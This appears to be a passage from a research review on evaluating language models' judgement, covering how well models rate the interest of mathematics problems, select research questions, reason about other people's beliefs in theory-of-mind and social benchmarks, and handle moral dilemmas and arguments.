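Mistral 7B's good result may come more from randomness than from judgement. The models answered at a temperature of 1.0, and a higher temperature makes a model's answers vary more between attempts. At 0.3, Mistral 7B's distance rose to 19.0. Asking one model 20 times is also more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people, and a consistent person would do badly on this measure too.

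Pooling the answers of several models reduced the distance to about the level between the human halves. Two or more of the 12 models can be combined in 4,083 ways, so the best pool could have won by luck. Mishra and colleagues checked this by choosing pools on some of the problems and scoring them on the rest, and the distance stayed at about 9.1. Although o3 had the worst distance on its own, the best pool includes it, presumably because o3 gives ratings that the Mistral models rarely give.

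The researchers recommend that systems for mathematical discovery use several models. Pooling their ratings should help a designer predict how divided opinion will be. It helps less with choosing a problem for a particular student, because the measure treats each problem separately. A pool could match the spread of people's ratings on every problem even if no model in it shared any one person's tastes.

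### Difficulty as a stand-in for interest

Mishra and colleagues calculated the R² between each person's interest and difficulty ratings. The mean was 0.47, but people varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The R² was 0.96 for o3, 0.93 for QwQ-32B, 0.90 for both DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen 235B, and 0.86 for GPT-5. These models' interest ratings therefore added little information beyond their difficulty ratings.

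The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each human figure comes from one person rating ten problems once each, while each model's figure comes from 18 problems, with 20 answers per problem averaged. Averaging reduces random variation, which usually raises the correlation. But averaging can't explain the whole gap, because Llama 4 Scout and Mistral 7B reached only 0.62 and 0.41 with the same averaging.

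If a model uses difficulty as a stand-in for interest, it should overrate problems that are merely laborious. One of the study's pairs shows how to check this. The original problem asks for 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101, and the variant asks for 999001 × 1001 − 999 × 1001001. Both equal 2 and can be solved with the same trick, so a rater who finds the variant more interesting because it looks harder is responding to the size of the numbers. A direct test would need many such pairs, in which both problems use the same idea but differ in how much calculation they require.

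The control question, "What is 28 + 13?", can also create a high R² by itself, because nearly everybody can see that it is both easy and dull. Suppose a model's ratings of the other 17 problems are uncorrelated with people's, both sets of ratings have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the model and people both give the control a 10. The R² over all 18 problems is then about 0.34, although the model has shown only that it can recognise a trivial sum. The control can inflate the noise ceiling and the correlation between interest and difficulty in the same way, for people as well as models. Recalculating every figure without it would show how much of the agreement concerns problems that somebody might choose to solve.

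Length of reasoning also seems to follow difficulty. On the school problems, the four models that the researchers class as reasoning models reasoned longer before calling a problem interesting than before calling it dull. Mishra and colleagues suggest that length could serve as a proxy for interest. But the models also reasoned longer about problems they rated difficult, so length may not indicate interest independently of difficulty. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the link between length and interest disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the models spending most of their reasoning on understanding such hard problems, whatever the verdict.

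### What Olympiad competitors value

Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 Olympiad. Each competitor rated four problems from past shortlists. Everyone rated one problem in common, but most of the others got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with a model's. The study therefore compares the reasons competitors and models give for finding problems interesting. Competitors marked how important 11 features, such as surprise, usefulness elsewhere, or a natural statement, are in general for making a problem interesting.

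For every feature, the competitors' answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Each model answered 50 times, and most models used only one or two of the four levels for a given feature. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B had a spread like the competitors'. As with the ratings, 50 answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from 48 people, so a narrow spread alone doesn't show bad judgement. But a system built on one model would apply one fixed idea of what makes a problem interesting.

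The reasons competitors chose most often for their ratings of individual problems were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. The last two describe the solution. Competitors could read it before rating, and some may have already solved the problem, so they were partly judging in hindsight. A mathematician choosing an open problem cannot know whether its solution will be elegant.

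### Problems that models wrote

Mistral 7B matched human ratings of interest well, but the problems it wrote were not rated more interesting than those of other models. Mishra and colleagues had Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B and o3 write 30 competition problems each. They discarded 12 of the 90 as invalid, all from Mistral 7B. A new group of 30 people then rated 24 of the remaining problems without knowing that a machine had written them. The average interest ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B, 62 for o3 and 63 for Qwen, too close to rank the models.

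People gave their highest average rating, 82.6, to Qwen's question about how many four-digit numbers have digits in odd positions that add up to the same total as those in even positions. But a high rating did not guarantee a good problem. An exercise by Mistral 7B, which asks for the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*, came second in its batch with 75.3. As printed, its equations give *d* = 11.4 and *i* = 3, so the usual whole-number remainder does not exist.

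The models were much worse at predicting ratings of these problems. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings (R² = 0.11), which could be chance with 24 problems. The models that had matched people best on the competition problems did no better than the others here. Mishra and colleagues point out that problems written by models differ from those written by people, so the material may have been unfamiliar. Another likely reason is that the new set had no problem like 28 + 13. Its lowest average rating was 43.5, so there were fewer easy distinctions to get right. A system that writes its own problems and then picks the best will have to choose among problems like these.

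### From competitions to research

Competition problems are a narrow sample of mathematics problems. The people who set them know that each has a solution and that a student can find it in the time allowed. There is no such guarantee for open problems, and their value depends on what other questions the answer would settle.

Gangloff gets closer to research by testing which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, the Lean library. Contributors list some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and some have names. The score is the chance that a method ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not, so guessing gets 50%. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, saw only the statements, without names, and scored 76% on main results, 81% on listed theorems and 77% on named ones. A formula that combines measurable features of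 the statement and the proof scored slightly higher, at 78%, 83% and 83%.

In that formula, a theorem scores higher when its proof is long relative to its statement and rests on a deep chain of earlier results. Depth alone scored 71% to 73%. Difficulty is therefore a reasonable guide to what mathematicians single out, but a model that relied on it would underrate important theorems with short proofs, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and overrate long routine calculations.

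Gangloff's formula needs the proof, so it only works on results that have already been proved. A second test, on research papers from 2010 to 2018, was to pick out the results that authors had stated in their introductions. A method using only features of the statement scored 53%, barely better than guessing, while the language model scored 67%. The model doesn't seem to have beaten guessing by remembering the papers, because it scored about three points higher on papers posted after its release.

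The language model judge was weaker at telling close alternatives apart. Gangloff had the same model write "dull" versions of 1,467 theorems, for example by restricting one to a special case or weakening its conclusion. With the most trivial versions removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, against 26% for a random choice. Models also struggled with definitions, and the judge scored only 55% at picking out a file's main ones. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it later makes possible, which nobody can tell from its form. A researcher starting a new area has to choose definitions and exact statements long before anyone has used them.

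Some research groups have let models propose research problems. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, built an agent that produced 665 problems in differential geometry. One model wrote each problem and another criticised it, and both prompts contained the same description of a good problem. Chen and Jiang found many of the problems valuable and new to experts, but they report no ratings, and they admit that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none is comparable to the Poincaré conjecture.

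Other groups have found it hard to produce novel conjectures. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) criticises earlier systems because many of their conjectures reduce immediately to known problems. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), some models first look for serious objections to the conjectures, such as an existing proof. Other models then act as judges, comparing two conjectures and deciding which better deserves research time. The judges see each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever comes first, but they may still prefer conjectures that sound difficult, so such judges need to be checked against mathematicians' choices.

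### Who decides what mathematics matters

All these tests treat people's choices as the standard. By late 2026, mathematicians were arguing about whether those choices should change. In an essay of 4 December, Braverman objects that the question "What will happen to mathematics?" turns mathematicians into spectators. Braverman argues that they should decide what they want to happen and bring it about, and that their training has given them the judgement to do this, even if machines now supply the proofs.

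Braverman argues that revising their standards is part of mathematicians' job, in reply to outsiders who sometimes accuse them of moving the goalposts when they stop being impressed by a machine's latest result. If somebody invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold. Likewise, if people give theorems their value, they may also revise it when proofs become easy to produce.

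The comparison with gold fits the prestige of proving something better than it fits the answer itself. In October, a model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that many other results then no longer needed an assumption they had depended on. Those consequences are the same however easy the proof was to produce. Mathematicians can decide how much to care about them, but a model could be good at tracing them.

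Braverman's argument for mathematicians' authority does not depend on people being better than machines at choosing questions. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, similarly plans for very capable AI and still wants institutions to deepen human understanding. Braverman adds, however, that mathematicians can serve as a credible reference point only while many people are actively doing mathematics.

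Deciding which of mathematicians' values should count is harder. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) argues that mathematicians say they value understanding but have built a system that rewards something else. A recent petition complained that people might be "forced" to abandon projects when a model proves the same result first, and Sussman asks who would be forcing them. If understanding were the main reward, a second proof by a different route would still be worth finishing. A model could therefore match the values mathematicians profess in surveys but not those they reward with publications and jobs, or the reverse.

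The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Braverman's position does not rule out that mistake, since a community that sets its own goals can set them for its own comfort. Stating the goals early is a partial safeguard. In April 2026, Bessis imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and urged mathematicians to say immediately whatever they would want to say afterwards. Bessis (2026) returned to the warning in *Beyond the theorem economy*, three days after the real proof appeared.

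In Gangloff's study, a single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the formula's advantage over guessing across the three ways of singling out theorems in Mathlib. This suggests that mathematicians' past choices are largely shared and fairly predictable, so a model could help by predicting them. But those weights give higher scores to theorems with long, deep proofs. If mathematicians decide that difficulty should count for less now that machines can overcome it, a model trained on their earlier choices will still make recommendations by the old standard.

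### Claims of research taste

The large releases of 2026 offer little evidence that laboratories' models can choose worthwhile mathematical problems. OpenAI's October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, described results on open problems and gave statistics on how many were attempted, but did not claim that the model had chosen them. Leech and colleagues count 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that the model was given. A success rate of about 9% on major open problems is remarkable, but the results only show which problems the model could make progress on. Whoever compiled the list had already judged which problems were worth solving.

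OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the model received. Leech and colleagues also report that the release covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, a ranking made by AI models. The ranking may be good, but using it to show that the results matter assumes that AI models can judge which problems are worth solving.

People also chose the problems in other cases. In August, OpenAI set a model on ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and Willison (2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other. Leslie Valiant had posed it in 1979, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes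 a benchmark of unsolved problems. Mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board decides whether each is at least "moderately interesting", so a model that does well has solved problems that people already thought worth solving.

In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted an essay predicting a stronger claim, that OpenAI would credit its internal model Bel with research taste. As evidence, OpenAI would start Bel on one problem from a mathematician's research area and let it find and solve all the related ones. The prediction is second-hand, and no result accompanies it. Even if Bel succeeded, the mathematician would have chosen the area, and Bel would not have had to decide which related problems were worth solving, because it would have solved them all.

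## Social situations: understanding people and acting on it

How much a problem is worth usually depends on what other people know, want and enjoy. Psychologists call the ability to reason about these things theory of mind, and their classic test of it is the false-belief test. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reprints one version. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The test-taker has to say where John, who doesn't know the cat was moved, will look for it when he comes home.

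The right answer is the basket. The reader knows that the cat is in the box, so answering correctly requires separating John's belief from the facts. Children begin to do this at about age four.

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, roughly as many as children of three and a half, and a 2022 version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 did better still, and Kosinski compared its performance to that of nine-year-olds.

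A model could pass many such tasks by always naming the place where the object used to be. So in the later version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski added to each task three control stories in which the character's belief is true, then a reversed version of all four stories. A model had to solve all eight to get credit. GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of the tasks under this rule, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again like six-year-olds. The rule is so strict that a model that solved each story 96.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get credit for only about 75% of the tasks (0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75). Pang, Pang and colleagues still asked for further controls, for example to rule out learned associations, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025).

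### Small changes to the stories

Ullman made small changes to stories that should have altered GPT-3.5's answers but mostly did not. When the containers were transparent, the model still gave a 94% probability that John thought the cat was where he had left it. It gave a 99% probability to the old place when asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself. In another story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam would expect chocolate even if Sam could not read (98%), or had filled the bag and written the label (87%). An accidental double space in the prompt flipped one answer.

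Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument works if people find the altered stories as easy as the originals, but they may not. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that GPT models did badly on altered stories, but found that the 757 people they tested also failed half of the alterations.

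The same study shows how a fixed habit can look like understanding. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and Jill has only just bought them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. In every story of this type, the correct answer is no. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on this one, possibly because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant. GPT-4 did worse than people, mostly because it replied that the story did not give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked which answer was more likely, GPT-4 was right every time.

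### Newer models and newly written stories

Newer models may have trained on Ullman's stories, since they are public. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1, on new stories with the same alterations. The models solved most of the stories, but nearly all the models failed two alterations, in which the character can see the object on entering the room because the container is transparent or the object is on top of something. In one case, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task in its reasoning and gave the classic answer, which was wrong.

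de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard without picturing the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, had found a more specific cause in earlier models, which often missed that seeing a transparent container means recognising what is in it. Both explanations point to a gap in common sense about seeing, more than in reasoning about beliefs. The expected answer is also debatable, because people coming home may well head for the place where they left something before they look around.

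Reasoning models can also assume that a character's belief is false when it is true. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who used a reworded version of an older benchmark. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief questions. The two models' averages were similar, at 64% and 59.5%, even though they tended to make opposite errors.

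Other researchers use programs to write the stories so that models cannot have memorised them. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) used this method and found that most models tracked events better than they tracked characters' beliefs about them. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on generated stories that Sclar and colleagues (2025) selected for their difficulty. Because GPT-4o is an old model and the stories were chosen to defeat it, this result is weak evidence of how often a current model would misread an ordinary situation.

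Sahin and colleagues examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-14B, solves the standard test internally. They compared stories about beliefs with stories about photographs, which can go out of date in the same way, and with computer code in which a copied list stays the same when the original changes. Largely the same components of the network responded in all three cases when a record no longer matched the world. When the researchers changed the activity of these components during belief questions, a change derived from the photograph stories shifted the answers at least as much as one derived from the belief stories. The model therefore seems to treat John's belief partly as it would any outdated record. This is enough to work out where John will look for the cat, but may not be enough to predict whether he will be annoyed.

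### SocialArena

Most everyday social situations have no single right answer, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Social Arena*, 2026) asked people to compare different models' responses. Their benchmark, SocialArena, has 5,702 scenarios and 17,676 human votes.

To cover many kinds of situation, the researchers built each scenario from six choices:

- whether the model serves a user or plays a character in a realistic scene;
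- whether two people or a group are involved;
- how they are related, with five options such as family, boss and employee, or strangers;
- whether one side's gain is the other's loss, both can gain or both can lose;
- which of five needs is at stake, from food and sleep to self-fulfilment;
- whether the setting is formal.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations. A Qwen model turned them into scenes with a few lines of dialogue, using keywords from random book chapters for variety. Automatic filters and human reviewers then removed trivial disputes, extreme events and conflicts in which only one side had a reasonable case.

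In one scene, Alex meets Jamie, a former colleague. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is shrinking. Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at 2 a.m. The model has to write what Alex says next.

Wang and colleagues separate three abilities: role-playing (staying in character), mental state reasoning (working out what Alex and Jamie feel, want and believe) and behavioural reasoning (choosing a good thing to say or do). The model first writes Alex's private thoughts under headings such as emotion, intention and belief, and then a reply of one to three sentences, so raters can judge the two separately.

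Raters see two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They pick the better one, or mark both as good or both as poor, and give written reasons. At least three people rate each pair, and the majority decides. The researchers then rank the models using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. All three raters agreed on 39% of the pairs, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. The winning answer was the longer one only 51% of the time, so raters were not just rewarding length.

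The votes also reflect the researchers' guidelines. Raters had to reject a compromise that makes a character look weak and causes trouble later, and be careful not to empathise with somebody who has cheated. Many people would accept these rules, but a different set could produce a different ranking.

GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8, all from late 2025 or January 2026, had the highest scores, which were similar. Some models scored well below others that they match in coding and science. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving ability. But smaller models scored lowest, so the independence can't be complete.

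The ranking also changed with the setting. The researchers split the data for each setting in half and compared how the two halves ranked the models. For conflict, friendship, family, romance and several other settings, the halves agreed well with each other but poorly with the rankings for other settings, so the differences were probably not just noise. Rankings for workplace, neighbour and business scenes closely followed those for conflict, because many of those scenes involve a conflict. A company that wants a model to help managers with difficult conversations would therefore learn little from testing how well it comforts friends.

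### AI judges against human raters

The researchers spent $132,400 recruiting and training raters. They compared four models' verdicts with human experts' verdicts on 152 pairs to find out whether AI judges could replace the raters.

| Judge | Same verdict as the experts | Reasons matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| A human rater | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45% | 18% |
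| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 25% |

Random guessing among the four possible verdicts would score 25%, but 44% of votes in the full dataset went to answer B. If the 152 pairs have a similar mix, a program that always answered B would do about as well as the AI judges. The sample is too small to rank the four judges, but the gap between them and the human rater is far too large to be due to chance.

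The human score may be inflated, though. Based on the agreement figures for the full dataset, two raters picked at random would give the same verdict on about 57% of pairs (0.39 + 0.53 ÷ 3). The 152 pairs may have been clearer than most, or the experts' cross-checked verdicts may have been easier to match than a single rater's. On typical pairs, the gap between an AI judge and a single human rater might be smaller than the one in the table.

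### Recognising a belief and using it

Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that models understand social situations much better than they act in them. They grouped 51,203 points from the raters' comments into 100 themes and found that six of the ten most common themes were about behaviour, such as whether a reply resolves a conflict or achieves anything. Comments on these themes were mostly negative.

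These numbers are weak evidence for the conclusion. Of the 100 themes, 60 concern behaviour, so we would expect six out of ten even if behaviour were no more of a problem than anything else. Comments on understanding were also mostly negative, and only those on role-playing were fairly balanced. Some themes filed under understanding, such as whether hurt feelings are soothed, also describe actions.

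Asking about understanding and behaviour in the same story is a cleaner test. *SimpleToM* (2024) does this with short stories that avoid words such as "notices", which would give the answer away. In a story of this kind, a shopper carries a sealed can of mouldy crisps to the till. The questions are whether the shopper knows about the mould, whether the shopper will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable.

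Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these tests to three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do and 26.2% of those about whether their behaviour was reasonable. Each question had two options, so the model usually picked the wrong answer on the last two types, and its overall score of 51.5% doesn't reflect random guessing. It seems to have predicted that characters would act on facts that only the reader knew, even though it correctly answered that the characters didn't know them.

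Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so the model already had much of the necessary ability but wasn't using it. Showing it worked examples raised the prediction score to 66.0% but lowered the score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues tested only small models, and the gap may be narrower in larger ones.

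### Acting on other people's beliefs

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that models that can state what somebody believes cannot always behave accordingly. Predicting a character's behaviour is still only answering a question, so in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour more directly by having the model act within the story. The model had to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make a character called Sally wrongly believe that a marble is in the basket, the model has to let her see it there, send her out, move the marble and keep her away. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

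GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. All 40 participants had first passed two easy tasks, so they were probably somewhat better than average at such tasks. Models and people were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues take this as a good sign for safety, but creating a false belief also takes more planning, because it requires hiding something.

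The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. In false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. If it had passed 80% of the question versions, it would have passed only about a third of the acting versions. GPT-5 showed no significant difference. The gap between understanding and acting therefore seems to depend on the model, and GPT-5 had largely closed it in this simple world, where characters only watch and go where the model sends them.

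*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in repeated games against programs that adapted to their play, as real people do. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect, so each side benefits from anticipating the other. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from people. GPT-4.1 did much worse than people, averaging 18.5, but reached 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's move first. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average. People had only three or four seconds per move, which may have held them back.

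A higher score doesn't always mean better understanding. Telling the models to predict first also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4 points, although its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's score rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Sohail and colleagues found that groups that switched moves more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict.

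### What each format can show

| Format | What it can show | What can raise the score without the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether a model can identify a belief or predict an action that has a definite answer | Memorised stories, telltale words, a habit of naming the old place |
| Written response | Whether it can produce a suitable reply without seeing any options | Pleasant wording, imitation of the raters' tastes, stated thoughts that did not shape the reply |
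| Live interaction | Whether it can carry out a plan and adjust when others respond | Tricks that work on a simple program, or unpredictable moves |

SocialArena's raters see only one written turn, so they can say whether Alex's reply sounds kind but have to imagine how Jamie would take it. A model that writes a warm opening line would do well even if it would handle the rest of the conversation badly. In a live test, researchers can see what happens next, but they need somebody or something to play the other side. People are slow and expensive, and a program may be easier to outwit. Testing the same problem in two formats, as Slater and colleagues do, is especially informative because it helps separate a failure to understand from a failure to act.

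### From understanding people to choosing problems

Judging what is worth doing involves predicting what others will find useful, fair or engaging, so weak social reasoning should make a model worse at choosing problems. This is an inference, because none of the studies above tested whether models that do better on social tests also choose better problems.

In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues found that people can infer what probably happened from who was praised or blamed. If a student blames George more than Amanda for a failed group project, listeners infer that George made less effort. Such inferences work because people largely share a sense of what deserves praise, and a model without that sense would probably struggle to predict how colleagues will receive a project. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments involved no language models and praising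 somebody's effort is different from judging whether a problem is worth solving.

The gap that Saxena and colleagues found suggests what such a failure might look like. A model asked to choose a puzzle for beginners might correctly state that they don't know a certain trick, then reject the puzzle as too easy because the trick solves it at once. Something similar may have happened in the board-game study, where GPT-5's estimates of fairness were closer to perfect play than to what beginners expected.

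Researchers could test the link by having models rate games or research questions twice, once directly and once after writing down what the intended players or readers know and want. If the second ratings were closer to people's ratings, and writing an equally long note on another subject did not help, then models would be making at least some bad choices of problem because they fail to use social knowledge they have.

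## Moral dilemmas and philosophical arguments: judging what is right or well argued

Predicting how people will feel about a choice is different from judging whether it is right. A manager may know that staff would be relieved to hear that their jobs are safe, but telling them so would still be wrong if it were false. In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have mostly tested only one part of moral judgement in language models. They distinguish the moral value problem, which is whether a model's answers reflect people's moral attitudes, from the moral norm problem, which is whether the model can identify the moral principles relevant to a case and apply them correctly.

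In the value problem, a model has to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the probability that a member of population π would reach judgement *j* on question *q*. In the norm problem, the model is given a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, and has to produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that derives *j* from *T*'s principles and the relevant features of the case.

Suppose 70% of people would break a promise to visit a friend to help a stranded stranger. A model that predicts 70% has solved the value problem for this question. But under a theory in which only an emergency excuses breaking a promise, the model has to base its answer on whether the stranger is in danger, regardless of what most people would do. A model could succeed at either task and fail at the other.

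Many researchers have measured models' values with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts people's moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness and loyalty. Kierans and colleagues object that the theory describes what people care about, but not which actions follow from those concerns. A utilitarian who cares about harm would add up the harm to everybody, while a Kantian with the same concern would refuse to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that prevented. A high score for caring about harm doesn't show which approach a model would take. In a 2024 study they cite, Nunes and colleagues gave models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between the two.

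Kierans and colleagues compared nine hand-picked benchmarks and found none that met all three of their requirements: a shared vocabulary of moral norms, scoring of the reasoning behind the verdict, and a test of whether the model can spot what is morally relevant in a situation. That sample can't represent the whole field, but *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, raises a similar concern that existing tests focus on whether models match human judgements.

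Some benchmarks score the reasoning, but this is also difficult. MoReBench, for example, checks whether a model's reasoning meets a list of criteria, and adjusts for length so that wordy answers gain no advantage. Kierans and colleagues point out that this method favours terse answers that meet the criteria without showing how the model reached its verdict.

### Right answers by imitation

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities draw a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

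A model can imitate suitable moral verdicts without understanding what makes them suitable. Its training text includes advice columns, ethics textbooks and many discussions of trolley problems, so it may judge a new case suitably because the case resembles old ones. Its explanation of the verdict may be imitation too. A better test is a case that looks familiar but differs in the one detail that matters, as in Ullman's altered false-belief stories.

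Haas and colleagues want researchers to use both adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, and a model recommends giving the kidney to the sicker patient. The recommendation should change if the researchers add that the kidney is incompatible with that patient, but not if they add that the patient supports an unpopular football team. A model that had only learned to favor the sicker patient would fail the first check, and one that responded to every new detail would fail the second.

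Real cases are harder to write. Haas and colleagues stress that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and that the relevance of each varies with context. Models also serve people around the world who disagree about morality, so a test that accepts only one verdict per case may penalise a reasonable answer.

A model's reasons matter in practice, even if its answers are good, because nobody can test every case in advance. A hospital that has seen a model handle 500 ordinary allocations well still needs some grounds for trusting it with an unusual one. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, the paper argues that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The paper proposes tests of this competence but leaves open how well any model would do.

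Test-writers can also give models too much help. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. If a story about the kidney mentions only illness and compatibility, its writer has already done much of the judging. Kilov and colleagues also fault earlier tests for rarely checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. A model that recommends a patient without asking about compatibility has made a serious mistake, even if the kidney happens to be compatible.

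### One dilemma, two wordings

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models' verdicts depended on irrelevant features of the question. Their first study compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the greater good, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. An early version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes prompting GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 either to give advice or to answer as if they were research participants.

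The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people, a tendency known as omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found this bias again in a second, preregistered study with 490 people. Unlike people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more naturalistic cases, in the models but not in the human participants.

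An invented example shows how the two biases differ. Suppose an employee has discovered a colleague's fraud and asks a model for advice. When the question is "Should I report it?", the model says no 80 times in 100, so it recommends reporting in 20% of its answers. When the question is "Should I keep quiet?", it says no 60 times in 100, so it recommends reporting in 60%. The choice is the same, but the rewording triples the model's support for reporting. A model with only an omission bias would favour silence equally under both wordings.

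Omission bias may not be a mistake. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and people who agree will often prefer inaction. The bias towards "no" is much stronger evidence of poor judgement, because no moral theory makes the rightness of an act depend on whether the question is worded so that approving of the act means answering "yes" or "no". The models named here are now old, and GPT-4o's results show that this bias was not universal even then. But the method is easy to repeat on every new model because it doesn't require agreement about the right verdict.

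### Reconstructing a moral argument

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to test the norm problem. It uses arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The researchers gave a model either the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the conclusion and asked for the premises. In their sample question, one premise is that it is not irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasant experiences cut off from reality. Another is that refusing would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered. The conclusion is that something besides pleasure is valuable in itself.

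An AI judge compared each answer with the expected claims. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match an expected one, recall is the share of the expected claims that the model found, and the score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, but much of this apparent weakness came from the question format. The instructions asked for all the conclusions that the premises support. A model that lists four possible conclusions, including the only expected one, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. When the researchers instead told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply, its score on questions that asked for premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

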